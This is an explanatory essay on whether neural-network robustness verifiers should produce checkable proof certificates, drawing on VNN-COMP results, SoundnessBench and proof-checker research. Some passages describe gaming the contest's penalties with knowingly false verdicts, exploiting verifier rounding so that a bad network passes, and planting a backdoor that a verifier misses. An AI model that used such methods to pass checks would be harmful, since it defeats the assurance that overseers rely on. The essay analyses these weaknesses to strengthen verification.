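# Should neural network robustness claims come with checkable certificates?

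## Robustness claims, verifiers and certificates

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove facts about how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Much of the work responds to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 report that changes too small for a person to see in an image can flip a network's answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision unit fails to recognise pedestrians. Programs called verifiers can now prove, for many networks and images, that no small change to the image flips the network's answer. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers since 2020.

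A verifier usually gives the user a one-word verdict without outputting its proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest contest, lists requiring verifiers to output their proofs as a longer-term goal. Journals and regulators could ask for the same. Whether the competition, journals or regulators should do so depends first on exactly what a verifier proves.

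### The claim

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, the pixel values, and computes one score for each class it knows. The class with the highest score is its answer. A local robustness claim concerns one network f, one example x and one radius ε:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring class of f(x′) is the highest-scoring class of f(x).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input number, so the claim allows every pixel value to change at once, each by at most ε.

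A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. At ε = 2/255, a radius common in research, each value may move up or down by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the network labels the picture "frog", the robustness claim is that it also labels every other picture within those limits "frog". Even if we count only whole steps, most values have five possible settings, so the number of pictures can exceed 10 to the power 2,000, which is too many to test.

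Definitions of robustness vary slightly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) requires the true class to keep the highest score, so a picture the network already misclassifies cannot count as robust. Other authors measure distance differently, or limit how far the scores may move instead of requiring the same class. All of these claims are local, so a proof about one frog picture does not apply to another.

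### Sat, unsat and the missing evidence

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input inside the allowed set for which some other class scores at least as high. It reads the network from one file and the question from another. At VNN-COMP, the second file describes the counterexample by giving a lower and an upper limit for every input number and the condition that another class scores at least as high. The one-line formula becomes a long file in this format. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of one for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes, and the whole file runs to a couple of thousand lines.

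The verdicts take their names from logic. A sat verdict (for "satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists and the claim is false, while an unsat verdict means that none exists and the claim holds. A verifier may also run out of time or stop without reaching a verdict. A verifier is sound if it never returns unsat when a counterexample exists.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons in a row, each applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The second multiplies that result by −2 and applies ReLU again to give the output. The problem is to determine whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1.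 Since x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, the first neuron gives at least 1. The second then applies ReLU to a number no greater than −2, which gives 0. The answer is "unsat", meaning that no allowed input produces an output in that range, and a reader can confirm it by following these steps. A verifier that only prints "unsat" for a network with millions of parameters gives its user no steps to follow.

A sat verdict is much easier to check than an unsat verdict, because the verifier can supply the counterexample. Anyone can run the network on that input and look at the output. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the input or whether the verifier has bugs, though rounding makes a few borderline cases awkward. An unsat verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) write in their conference slides for *Generating and Checking DNN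 Verification Proofs* that "sat comes with counterexample; but unsat has no evidence!" In 2022, Isac and colleagues knew of no verifier that could produce proofs of unsat verdicts. A few research versions now can, but VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs.

Habit explains only part of this. The verification problem is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks with simple limits on inputs and outputs, so every sat verdict has a short piece of evidence. Isac and colleagues point out that if every unsat verdict had one too, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Proofs of unsat verdicts always exist for these networks, but some are probably very long.

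### How a verifier reaches "unsat"

Most leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound. Bounding means computing a range that is sure to contain the network's output over the whole input set. If every value in that range gives a correct answer, the proof is complete, as in the toy network above. Often the range is too wide. Take y = ReLU(x) − x, with x between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 1, so adding the ranges gives a lower bound of −1, although y is never negative. Branching gives a tighter bound by treating two cases separately. When x is at least 0, y is x − x, which is 0. When x is below 0, y is −x, which is positive. A verifier does the same with the neurons of a large network. It splits the problem into a case where a chosen neuron is off and a case where it is on, bounds the output in each, and splits further wherever the bounds are still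 too loose.

Duong and colleagues work through a network with four hidden neurons, and so sixteen on-off patterns. The verifier first splits on the fourth neuron and closes the "off" case at once, which covers eight patterns. It then splits the "on" case on the second neuron, where "off" again closes and covers four more. A split on the first neuron closes the remaining four, two on each side. Four closed cases cover all sixteen patterns, and a list of those cases is already the outline of a proof. This saving is not guaranteed. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) warn in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the proof grows with the number of splits.

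### Who has to be trusted

A certificate is a file that the verifier writes along with its verdict so that another program can confirm the verdict. For a sat verdict, the counterexample is enough. For an unsat verdict, the certificate is a proof, which the verifier builds by recording the steps of its search, a technique called proof logging. A second program, the checker, reads the network, the claim and the certificate, and accepts or rejects the certificate. If a bug in the verifier leaves a gap in its reasoning, a correct checker rejects the certificate.

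Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider the alternative, proving the verifier itself correct, close to infeasible because a mature verifier is a large library that runs on several platforms and keeps changing. A checker can be much smaller because it does no searching. It only has to confirm that the listed cases cover everything and that each one is impossible, without deciding which neuron to split. Duong and colleagues put two leading verifiers at about 20,000 lines of code each and their own checker at 800.

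The 800-line checker also calls Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, for each closed case, and relies on its answers being correct. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to imply the claim. Here it includes Gurobi and the code that reads the network file. Desmartin and colleagues made their trusted base smaller by writing a checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. They used exact arithmetic throughout and proved that the checker accepts no false proof. Two checkers that accept the same verdict can therefore justify quite different amounts of confidence in it.

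### Three meanings of "certified"

Machine learning papers often report "certified accuracy", which Melis and colleagues use to mean the share of test examples on which a verifier proves the network robust. Ladner and colleagues include a typical case, a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 83.54% of the test pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255. The second figure comes from about 6,600 unsat verdicts by α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 contest. The verifier ran out of time on another 658 of the 10,000 pictures. "Certified" here means that the verifier returned unsat, and a researcher can report the percentage without keeping any proofs.

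A certificate, as defined above, is a file that others can test. In the third use of the term, public authorities certify products. The aerospace company Collins contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP and explained that aircraft makers need approval from certification authorities for products that contain machine learning. Such an authority judges both the product and how its maker built it, so a robustness proof could be at most one part of the evidence.

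A high certified accuracy can be badly wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies robustness without any search. It computes a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads every other by more than ε times that constant, no input change of size ε can alter which score wins. This guarantee holds only if the constant is a true upper limit, and the routine that computed it had a bug that appeared when a network's weights were very small.

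To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with no attempt to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes offset each other, so the network stayed about as sensitive to its input as before, but the program now computed constants that were far too small. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58 in Euclidean distance. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had passed, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

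The theorem behind the method was correct, but the code had an error. Readers could not have noticed it from the percentage. People found it only by suspecting the program and attacking the network. If their attacks had failed, the claims could still have been false.

### The argument for a requirement

One faulty program does not justify requiring certificates from everyone. The argument for requiring them depends on five premises, each of which can be disputed.

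1. Wrong unsat verdicts occur and escape notice. If verifiers hardly ever erred, or if comparing several of them exposed every error, certificates would add little.

2. Checkable certificates can be defined. A rule needs a kind of proof that verifiers of different designs can write and that a simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues built one for a single verifier, Marabou. Duong and colleagues aim at a format that several can share.

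3. Requirements have worked elsewhere. The main precedent is the SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be made true. It faces the same asymmetry between its two answers. This premise is an argument from analogy, and it is only as good as the likeness between Boolean formulas and networks full of real numbers.

4. The cost is bearable. Someone must log the proof, store it and check it, and long searches make long proofs. Work such as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) exists because memory use and checking time are real obstacles. A rule that only small networks could satisfy might push research towards small networks.

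5. The certified statement matters for assurance. A flawless proof may concern a mathematical idealisation of the network and not the program that runs in the car, or a set of pixel changes that has little to do with the dangers on the road. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, a project to define and verify networks inside a theorem prover, observe that a robustness certificate for a wrongly exported network "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

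## Wrong verdicts and what present safeguards miss

VNN-COMP supplies much of the public evidence about verifier errors, because several verifiers answer the same questions there and lose points for wrong answers. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen verifiers on the main track's 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a claim and a time limit. The results help test the first premise, that wrong unsat verdicts occur and escape notice.

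### How the contest scores a verdict

Under the rules set out by Ladner and colleagues, a correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores 0. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) already gave the same figures. Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so the organisers settle disagreements by testing counterexamples. A sat verdict is correct if its counterexample works, and an unsat verdict stands unless another verifier produces a working counterexample.

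The penalty looks severe, since one error cancels fifteen correct verdicts. Let r be the chance that an unsat verdict is both wrong and caught. Answering "unsat" then gains 10 points with probability 1 − r and loses 150 with probability r, so it beats "unknown" when

10(1 − r) − 150r > 0, that is, when r < 1/16.

A team that cares only about points should therefore hold back an unsat verdict when r is above 6.25%. r is the product of two chances: the chance p that the verdict is wrong, and the chance c that somebody catches a wrong verdict. When rivals find every counterexample, c is 1 and the team should answer only if p is below 6.25%. When they find one counterexample in four, answering raises the team's expected score as long as p is below 25%. When they find fewer than one in sixteen, answering "unsat" raises it even if the team knows that the verdict is wrong. The penalty is thus weakest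 where counterexamples are hardest to find, and those are the problems for which people most need a verifier, because a simple search for counterexamples cannot settle them.

The way the organisers add up points weakens this safeguard further. They group related problems into benchmarks and give each verifier a score out of 100 on each benchmark, relative to the best verifier there. A negative total counts as zero, so once a verifier's total on a benchmark falls below zero, further errors there don't lower its score. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the verifier NeuralSAT finished with −3,270 points and a newcomer called Agate with −97,530, and both scored 0.

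The verifier SobolBox shows how the arithmetic works in practice. It samples inputs, uses optimisation to find the highest and lowest outputs it can, and returns unsat if that range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so this proves nothing, and SobolBox's developer describes its unsat verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, nevertheless credit it with 1,122 unsat verdicts in that year's main ranking, the third-highest total among seven verifiers. They also list 55 incorrect results. Even if all 55 were false unsat verdicts, the error rate would be 4.7%, below 1/16, and the unsat verdicts would still have earned SobolBox at least 2,970 points net, before conversion to benchmark scores.

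Guessing still left SobolBox in last place, but it received credit for more unsat verdicts than PyRAT, a verifier designed to compute bounds guaranteed to contain every output. In 2026 the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 unsat verdicts, including nine on a benchmark of image-generating networks where no other verifier had more than eight.

### Borderline counterexamples

Computers round their results, and different machines can round differently. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a claim on one machine and narrowly failed to break it on another. They had not noticed this in earlier years. They responded by publishing two sets of results, one requiring the output to violate the claim exactly and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

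The number of incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 in the first set to 495 in the second. Each verifier's increase equals the drop in its credited unsat verdicts, so all 433 additional penalties were for unsat verdicts. SobolBox accounts for 382 of them, NNV for 19, CORA for 18, NeuralSAT for 12 and PyRAT for 2.

Some of those verdicts may have been right. Suppose a claim fails only if a wrong class's score reaches the right class's score, and the smallest gap between them over the whole input set is half a millionth. The claim is true, so "unsat" is correct. But with a tolerance of one millionth, a rival verifier can submit that near miss as a counterexample, and the verifier that correctly answered "unsat" loses 150 points.

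The 2026 rules remove this problem. A counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the claim exactly, the counterexample counts in full and overturns any unsat verdict on the same problem. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted it still earns its 10 points, but no other verifier loses points.

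This rule protects sound verifiers, which matters more for a fair ranking than catching every borderline error. But two contradictory verdicts can both earn full points, and a false unsat verdict stands if rivals find only borderline counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They add that the numerical details of how the network runs can still change the result in very close cases, a difficulty that also affects certificates.

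### What the 2026 penalties contain

The 2026 organisers counted 1,135 errors in the main track under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The heading covers false unsat verdicts and sat verdicts whose counterexample is invalid or missing. The latter are much less worrying because they are easy to detect.

| Verifier | Errors | Where they occurred | Verdicts credited |
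|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware detection 2, two others 1 each | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | shifted digit images 7, aircraft collision avoidance 3 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | 1,776 |
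| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | 3,164 |

Agate's 955 errors provide little evidence about false proofs. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, reports that a last-minute bug made it write invalid counterexamples, and that he has since fixed the bug. The results fit this account. On safeNLP, where 662 problems have valid counterexamples, Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for any sat verdict.

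Comparing the verifiers problem by problem only partly separates the two kinds of error among the remaining 180. If the right answer is unsat, a penalised verifier must have wrongly answered sat. Three leading verifiers solved all 186 collision-avoidance problems and found counterexamples for 47. ACT received credit for 46 of those 47, so at least two of its three penalties were on unsat problems and were therefore false sat verdicts.

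The same reasoning supports a weaker conclusion about NeuralSAT. It got 390 of the 418 safeNLP problems whose answer is unsat right, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties can be for false sat verdicts. At least 58 penalties fell on problems that do have counterexamples, where the cause could be a false unsat verdict or a bad counterexample file. We therefore cannot determine from the totals how many false unsat verdicts the contest exposed.

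They also don't show how many it missed. Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT and Vibecheck (an AI-written verifier that came second) received no penalties. This is good evidence that their verdicts are correct on problems where rivals can find the counterexamples, but little evidence on problems where rivals can't.

A benchmark of small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, illustrates the difference. It excludes every problem for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and its proposers warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026 ACT returned unsat on all 200 problems. The next best verifier, α,β-CROWN, returned unsat on 123 and scored 61.5 out of 100, because scores are relative to the best verifier. Nobody has shown any of ACT's 200 verdicts to be wrong, and ACT may handle these networks better, but the contest provides no way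 to tell whether its verdicts are correct.

One reason for doubt is that in 2023 the verifier Marabou also returned unsat on every problem in this benchmark, and its verdicts turned out to be unsound. Brix and colleagues credit the rival α,β-CROWN team with the discovery. Marabou had passed part of the problem to the optimisation program Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when one did. A certificate could catch such an error only if the checker did not rely on Gurobi for the same step.

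### Tests with known answers

The organisers can avoid relying on rivals by using problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark this way. He generated 50 Boolean formulas that can be made true and 50 that cannot, with up to 100 variables each, and turned each formula into a network.

The network has one input for each variable, and each input can take any value from 0 to 1. Its first output reaches 1 if the inputs make the formula true. Its second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula can be made true.

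Four verifiers solved all 100 problems in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that the organisers use for comparison, made fourteen errors, and CORA made one. The organisers did not yet score results against the known answers, but they say they will explore doing so. This would have made little difference in 2026 because eight verifiers found all 50 counterexamples, and most errors the benchmark catches could be found by comparing verifiers' results.

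A harder test needs counterexamples that its designers know but the usual attacks miss. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to hide such counterexamples. They started from random points with random labels, and for half of the points chose a nearby input that the finished network should get wrong. They then trained the network to misclassify the chosen inputs but resist attacks everywhere else around each point, although these two aims conflict.

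Two techniques made this possible. The first limits the wrong class's lead at the chosen input, because a large lead creates a slope that attacks can follow. The second trains the network against the attacks from the last 300 rounds. Trials that used only the latest attack produced no hidden counterexamples.

They then attacked each finished network much harder, with up to 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample that an attack found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks they examined closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified point. The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs, so that most verifiers can handle them.

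The researchers tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. Most of the networks exposed no false unsat verdicts, but some failures were complete:

- On a network with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image by their averages, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned unsat on all nine problems with hidden counterexamples when they split on neurons. When they split on inputs instead, they did so on six and three of the nine. The version of α,β-CROWN was the one that had won VNN-COMP in 2024.
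- The 2023 version of Marabou returned unsat on 19 of 20 problems with vision transformers, and on all ten problems with one network that used the tanh function in place of ReLU.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false unsat verdicts, though neither could run the vision transformers.

The pooling error came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Its code was correct only for patches that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for others. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that its error came from the way it passes quadratic problems to Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

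Cross-checking two verifiers can miss errors in code they share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same wrong verdict on each of these nine problems because both relied on the same faulty library. A reader could take their agreement as strong confirmation, since they are separate programs by separate teams.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how large an error their benchmark could miss. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT so that each discarded a random share of the new cases that branch and bound creates. This is a serious bug, because a proof by cases must cover every case. On the four networks they tried, no false unsat verdict appeared until the programs discarded at least 38% of the new cases, and on one network 44%.

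The likely reason is that the search did not finish. Each split produces two new cases, so a program that discards 30% of them keeps 1.4 on average, and the number of cases keeps growing until time runs out. A timeout is not a false verdict, so the test doesn't detect the error. The same program could return false verdicts on easier problems that it finishes. A checker would reject its proofs even if only one case were missing.

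Hidden counterexamples also become less useful as attacks improve. The 2026 contest included 60 problems built on the same idea. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of them, and Vibecheck found counterexamples to 39. Zhou and colleagues foresaw this and advised retraining the networks whenever a stronger attack appears. That requires continuing work, and each new set covers only the kinds of layer its designers thought to include.

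### Rounding errors inside verifiers

Rounding can also make a verifier return a false unsat verdict even when its method is correct and its code does what the programmers intended. Computers store only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0 instead of 1. If a verifier computes a bound from sums like this, the bound can exclude outputs that the network produces.

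Two groups deliberately exploited rounding errors. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), found inputs that violated robustness claims a verifier had proved for an ordinary trained network. Dániel Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), designed networks in which rounding made a verifier's result differ radically from the true robustness. They used the technique to add a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a network's answer) that the verifier missed entirely. Slightly perturbing the network's weights defeated their attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

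These attacks are several years old, and some developers now allow for rounding. The PyRAT team, for example, says that its tool's bounds remain sound under rounding on ordinary processors. It does not claim this for graphics processors, which most of the leading verifiers rely on for their speed.

An accidental rounding error of this kind is probably rare and small, but someone who wants a bad network to pass can choose its weights to exploit the verifier's rounding. Contest penalties don't protect against this, because the contest's networks come from researchers who have no reason to cheat. A checker that uses exact arithmetic, like the one Desmartin and colleagues wrote, would reject a proof step that holds only because of rounding.

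### Whether better penalties and tests would be enough

A defender of the present system can point to a good record achieved without certificates. In 2026 α,β-CROWN earned credit for 3,164 verdicts and received one penalty. Vibecheck, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN, which come from different teams, agreed on all 186 collision-avoidance problems. The seeded tests found real bugs, and developers fixed the one in auto_LiRPA, a library that several verifiers share.

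The organisers could also tighten the rules with little effort by scoring against known answers wherever these exist, adding more planted counterexamples and raising the penalty. With a penalty of P points instead of 150, answering "unsat" gains points on average when r is below 10/(10 + P), so a penalty of 990 would lower the limit from 6.25% to 1%. But no penalty works if nobody finds the counterexamples. If rivals catch one false verdict in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 9,990 points to deter even a team that knows its verdict is wrong. Such a penalty would also punish honest teams heavily for a single mistake, and might drive them away.

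Cross-checks have a similar limit, because they are scarcest on the hardest problems. One 2026 benchmark consists of 60 robustness claims about networks trained to be robust, and many of the claims were chosen because they take a verifier a long time. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the claims, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6, and no other verifier proved any. At least five of α,β-CROWN's verdicts therefore have no support from Vibecheck. Rival verifiers are least able to confirm verdicts like these, which show progress in the field.

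Outside the contest, researchers often run only one verifier. The certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, for example, depends on the unsat verdicts of one program. Running a second verifier on all 10,000 pictures would take a lot of computation, and agreement between the two would be weak evidence if both used the same library for their bounds.

A verifier that does well on tests is usually right about problems like those in the tests. That is enough for ranking verifiers, since a few undetected errors will seldom change the order. It is less satisfactory for someone who must rely on one verdict about one network, which may have an unusual layer or weights that an untrusted supplier chose. The pooling bug, for example, affected only layers with unusual settings, so tests on networks without such layers could not reveal it.

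The evidence supports a limited form of the first premise. Leading verifiers have returned false unsat verdicts, and present safeguards are weakest on hard problems, in shared code and against deliberate attacks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such errors occur, and they may be rare among the best verifiers. Tests also have a practical advantage over certificates because they work on any verifier, whatever its design. Zhou and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a benchmark, since Isac and colleagues' proof-producing method was specific to one verifier.

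## What should count as a checkable certificate

A rule that requires certificates must state what a certificate file has to contain and how much work the checker may do. The second premise, that checkable certificates can be defined, is easiest to test on a network small enough to verify by hand.

### A proof by addition

The network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Its output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the claim is that y is always below 1.1. This is true because, for any x, one neuron is 0 and the other equals |x|, so y never exceeds 1.

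Interval arithmetic cannot show this because it computes a range for each neuron separately. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 2, without accounting for the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large at once.

A better bound comes from a straight line. The graph of ReLU is flat up to 0 and then rises, so between any two of its points it never goes above the line that joins them, called a chord. For a neuron whose input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the chord gives

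ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that no linear upper bound can be tighter if l and u are all we know about s. Here l is −1 and u is 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1.

To turn this into a certificate, suppose that a counterexample exists, so that y is at least 1.1. Then four inequalities must all hold:

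h₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2

h₂ + x/2 ≤ 1/2

y − h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0

−y ≤ −1.1

Multiplying each constraint by 1 and adding them cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false, so no counterexample exists. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1, 1). For a large network, a verifier may search for a long time before it finds suitable multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

The checker must also check the chords themselves. Suppose a faulty verifier used the range −0.5 to 0.5 for x. Its chords would be h₁ ≤ x/2 + 1/4 and h₂ ≤ −x/2 + 1/4, which add up to y ≤ 0.5. This bound is false, since x = 1 gives y = 1, but a checker that tested only the addition would accept it as proof that y stays below 0.6.

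Splitting into cases proves the original claim without chords. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. This certificate is a tree with one split and two leaves, and each leaf has its own short list of multipliers. The checker must also confirm that the two cases cover every input. Chords alone are enough here, but large networks often need splits as well.

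### Farkas' lemma and Marabou's proof tree

Multipliers like these exist for every contradictory set of linear constraints. Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of variables and each row of A and b describes one inequality. Farkas' lemma states that no v satisfies them all exactly when there is a list of multipliers λ with

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The multipliers cannot be negative, because a negative one would reverse its inequality. λᵀA = 0 means that all the variables cancel, and λᵀb < 0 means that a negative number remains on the right. If some v satisfied the constraints, we would have 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. A checker relies only on this easy half of the lemma. The harder half guarantees that a verifier can always find multipliers when the constraints contradict each other. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*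 (2025) shows that the time needed to check the multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the numbers.

Isac and colleagues adapted the lemma for the verifier Marabou, which represents a network as a set of equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper bound. Their certificate has one multiplier for each equation. The checker adds up the multiplied equations to get a new equation with 0 on the right. It then computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds. If that value is below 0, the equation has no solution within the bounds.

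This version works even when the multipliers are slightly inaccurate. In the example above, changing the first multiplier from 1 to 0.999 means that x and h₁ no longer cancel, so the strict condition λᵀA = 0 fails. The combined inequality becomes 0.0005x − 0.001h₁ ≤ −0.1005. Since x is at least −1 and h₁ is at most 1, the left side is at least −0.0015, so the inequality still cannot hold. A verifier can compute its multipliers in fast, rounded arithmetic, as long as the checker does its own sums carefully.

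Linear constraints cannot fully describe a ReLU neuron, so Marabou also splits cases, and its certificate is a tree that copies the search. Each branching point names the neuron that Marabou split on. Isac and colleagues give the tree for the toy network described earlier, where x₁ lies between 2 and 3, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the question is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

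- If the first neuron is off, its input b₁ is at most 0. Multiplying the equation for b₁ by −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, but the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.
- If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is below 0.25. The leaf only names the variable whose bounds clash.
- If both are on, the second neuron's input b₂ is at least 0. The multipliers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 combine the five equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, but the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

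Trees would grow very large if Marabou had to split on every neuron, so it also tightens the bounds of variables as it works. Multipliers can justify the tighter bounds that follow from the linear equations, but other bounds depend on how ReLU behaves. For example, if a neuron's input is at most 0, so is its output. The certificate records such a step as a lemma, which contains the multipliers that prove the input's bound, along with the name of the rule used to derive the output's bound from it.

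One lemma can replace both splits in the toy network. The first neuron's output is never negative, and the network multiplies it by −2, so the second neuron's input is at most 0. By the rule, its output is also at most 0 and cannot reach 0.25. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists all eight of Marabou's rules of this kind for ReLU. The checker's developers must approve each rule in advance, so a verifier that uses a new one needs a new version of the checker. Marabou also learns many lemmas that turn out to be useless. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes how to drop them by tracing back from each leaf to the bounds that its multipliers use.

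The checker first compares the problem at the top of the tree with the original query. It then walks down the tree, confirms that each split covers both states of a real neuron, updates the bounds, and tests every lemma and leaf.

A rejected certificate does not mean that the claim is false. Isac and colleagues checked the proof trees that the verifier Marabou produced for 113 unsat verdicts on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and 97 passed completely. Most of the others had only a few failed leaves, and 77 leaves failed in total, out of more than 1.46 million. The researchers gave these to cvc5, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, which found that all of them were contradictory. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, but some of its proofs were faulty. A sensible rule would treat a rejected certificate as a missing proof rather than penalise the verifier for a wrong verdict.

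The trees also leave out Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before proof logging starts. An error in preprocessing could therefore produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. In later tests by Desmartin and colleagues, Marabou settled some problems during preprocessing and produced no proof for them. A rule should require the certificate to start from the original network and claim.

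### A checker with its own proof

Isac and colleagues wrote their checker in C++ with ordinary floating-point numbers. The checker is much simpler than Marabou, but a programming or rounding error could still make it accept a false proof.

The Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct, which removes both risks for the part of the work it covers. Imandra runs the same code that it proves theorems about, so the proof applies to the program people use rather than to a separate mathematical description of it. Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a tree, no values of the variables satisfy the constraints at the top of the tree.

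Their proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, the easy half of Farkas' lemma shows that accepted multipliers rule out every solution. At a split, a neuron is either off or on, so any solution of the larger problem also solves at least one of the two smaller ones. If neither smaller problem has a solution, the larger one has none. Repeating this argument up the tree shows that the whole problem has no solution. The proof of Farkas' lemma, including its auxiliary lemmas, took nearly 200 lines.

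The theorem applies to a simpler kind of certificate than Marabou normally writes. The 2024 version of the checker handled all eight ReLU rules, each with a proof of validity, but a theorem about the whole program was left for future work. The 2025 version has that theorem for trees made of splits and leaf multipliers, and the researchers switched off Marabou's ReLU lemmas for the tests. A verifier usually needs more splits without lemmas, so the strongest guarantee currently applies to a less efficient form of proof. Both the C++ checker and the Imandra checker accepted all 456 proofs in those tests.

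### Recording only the case splits

Marabou can write multipliers because the simplex method, which it uses to solve linear constraints, produces them as a by-product. The fastest verifiers mostly compute bounds in other ways. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong and colleagues therefore propose the activation pattern tree format (APTP), in which the verifier records only the case splits from its reasoning.

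For the four-neuron network described earlier, the file lists the inputs, outputs and neurons, the limits from the claim, and the four closed cases. The case covering eight on-off patterns is written as a single condition, that the fourth neuron's input is below 0. The file contains no weights, bounds or multipliers. Verifiers need few changes to produce it, and Duong and colleagues adapted both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to do so.

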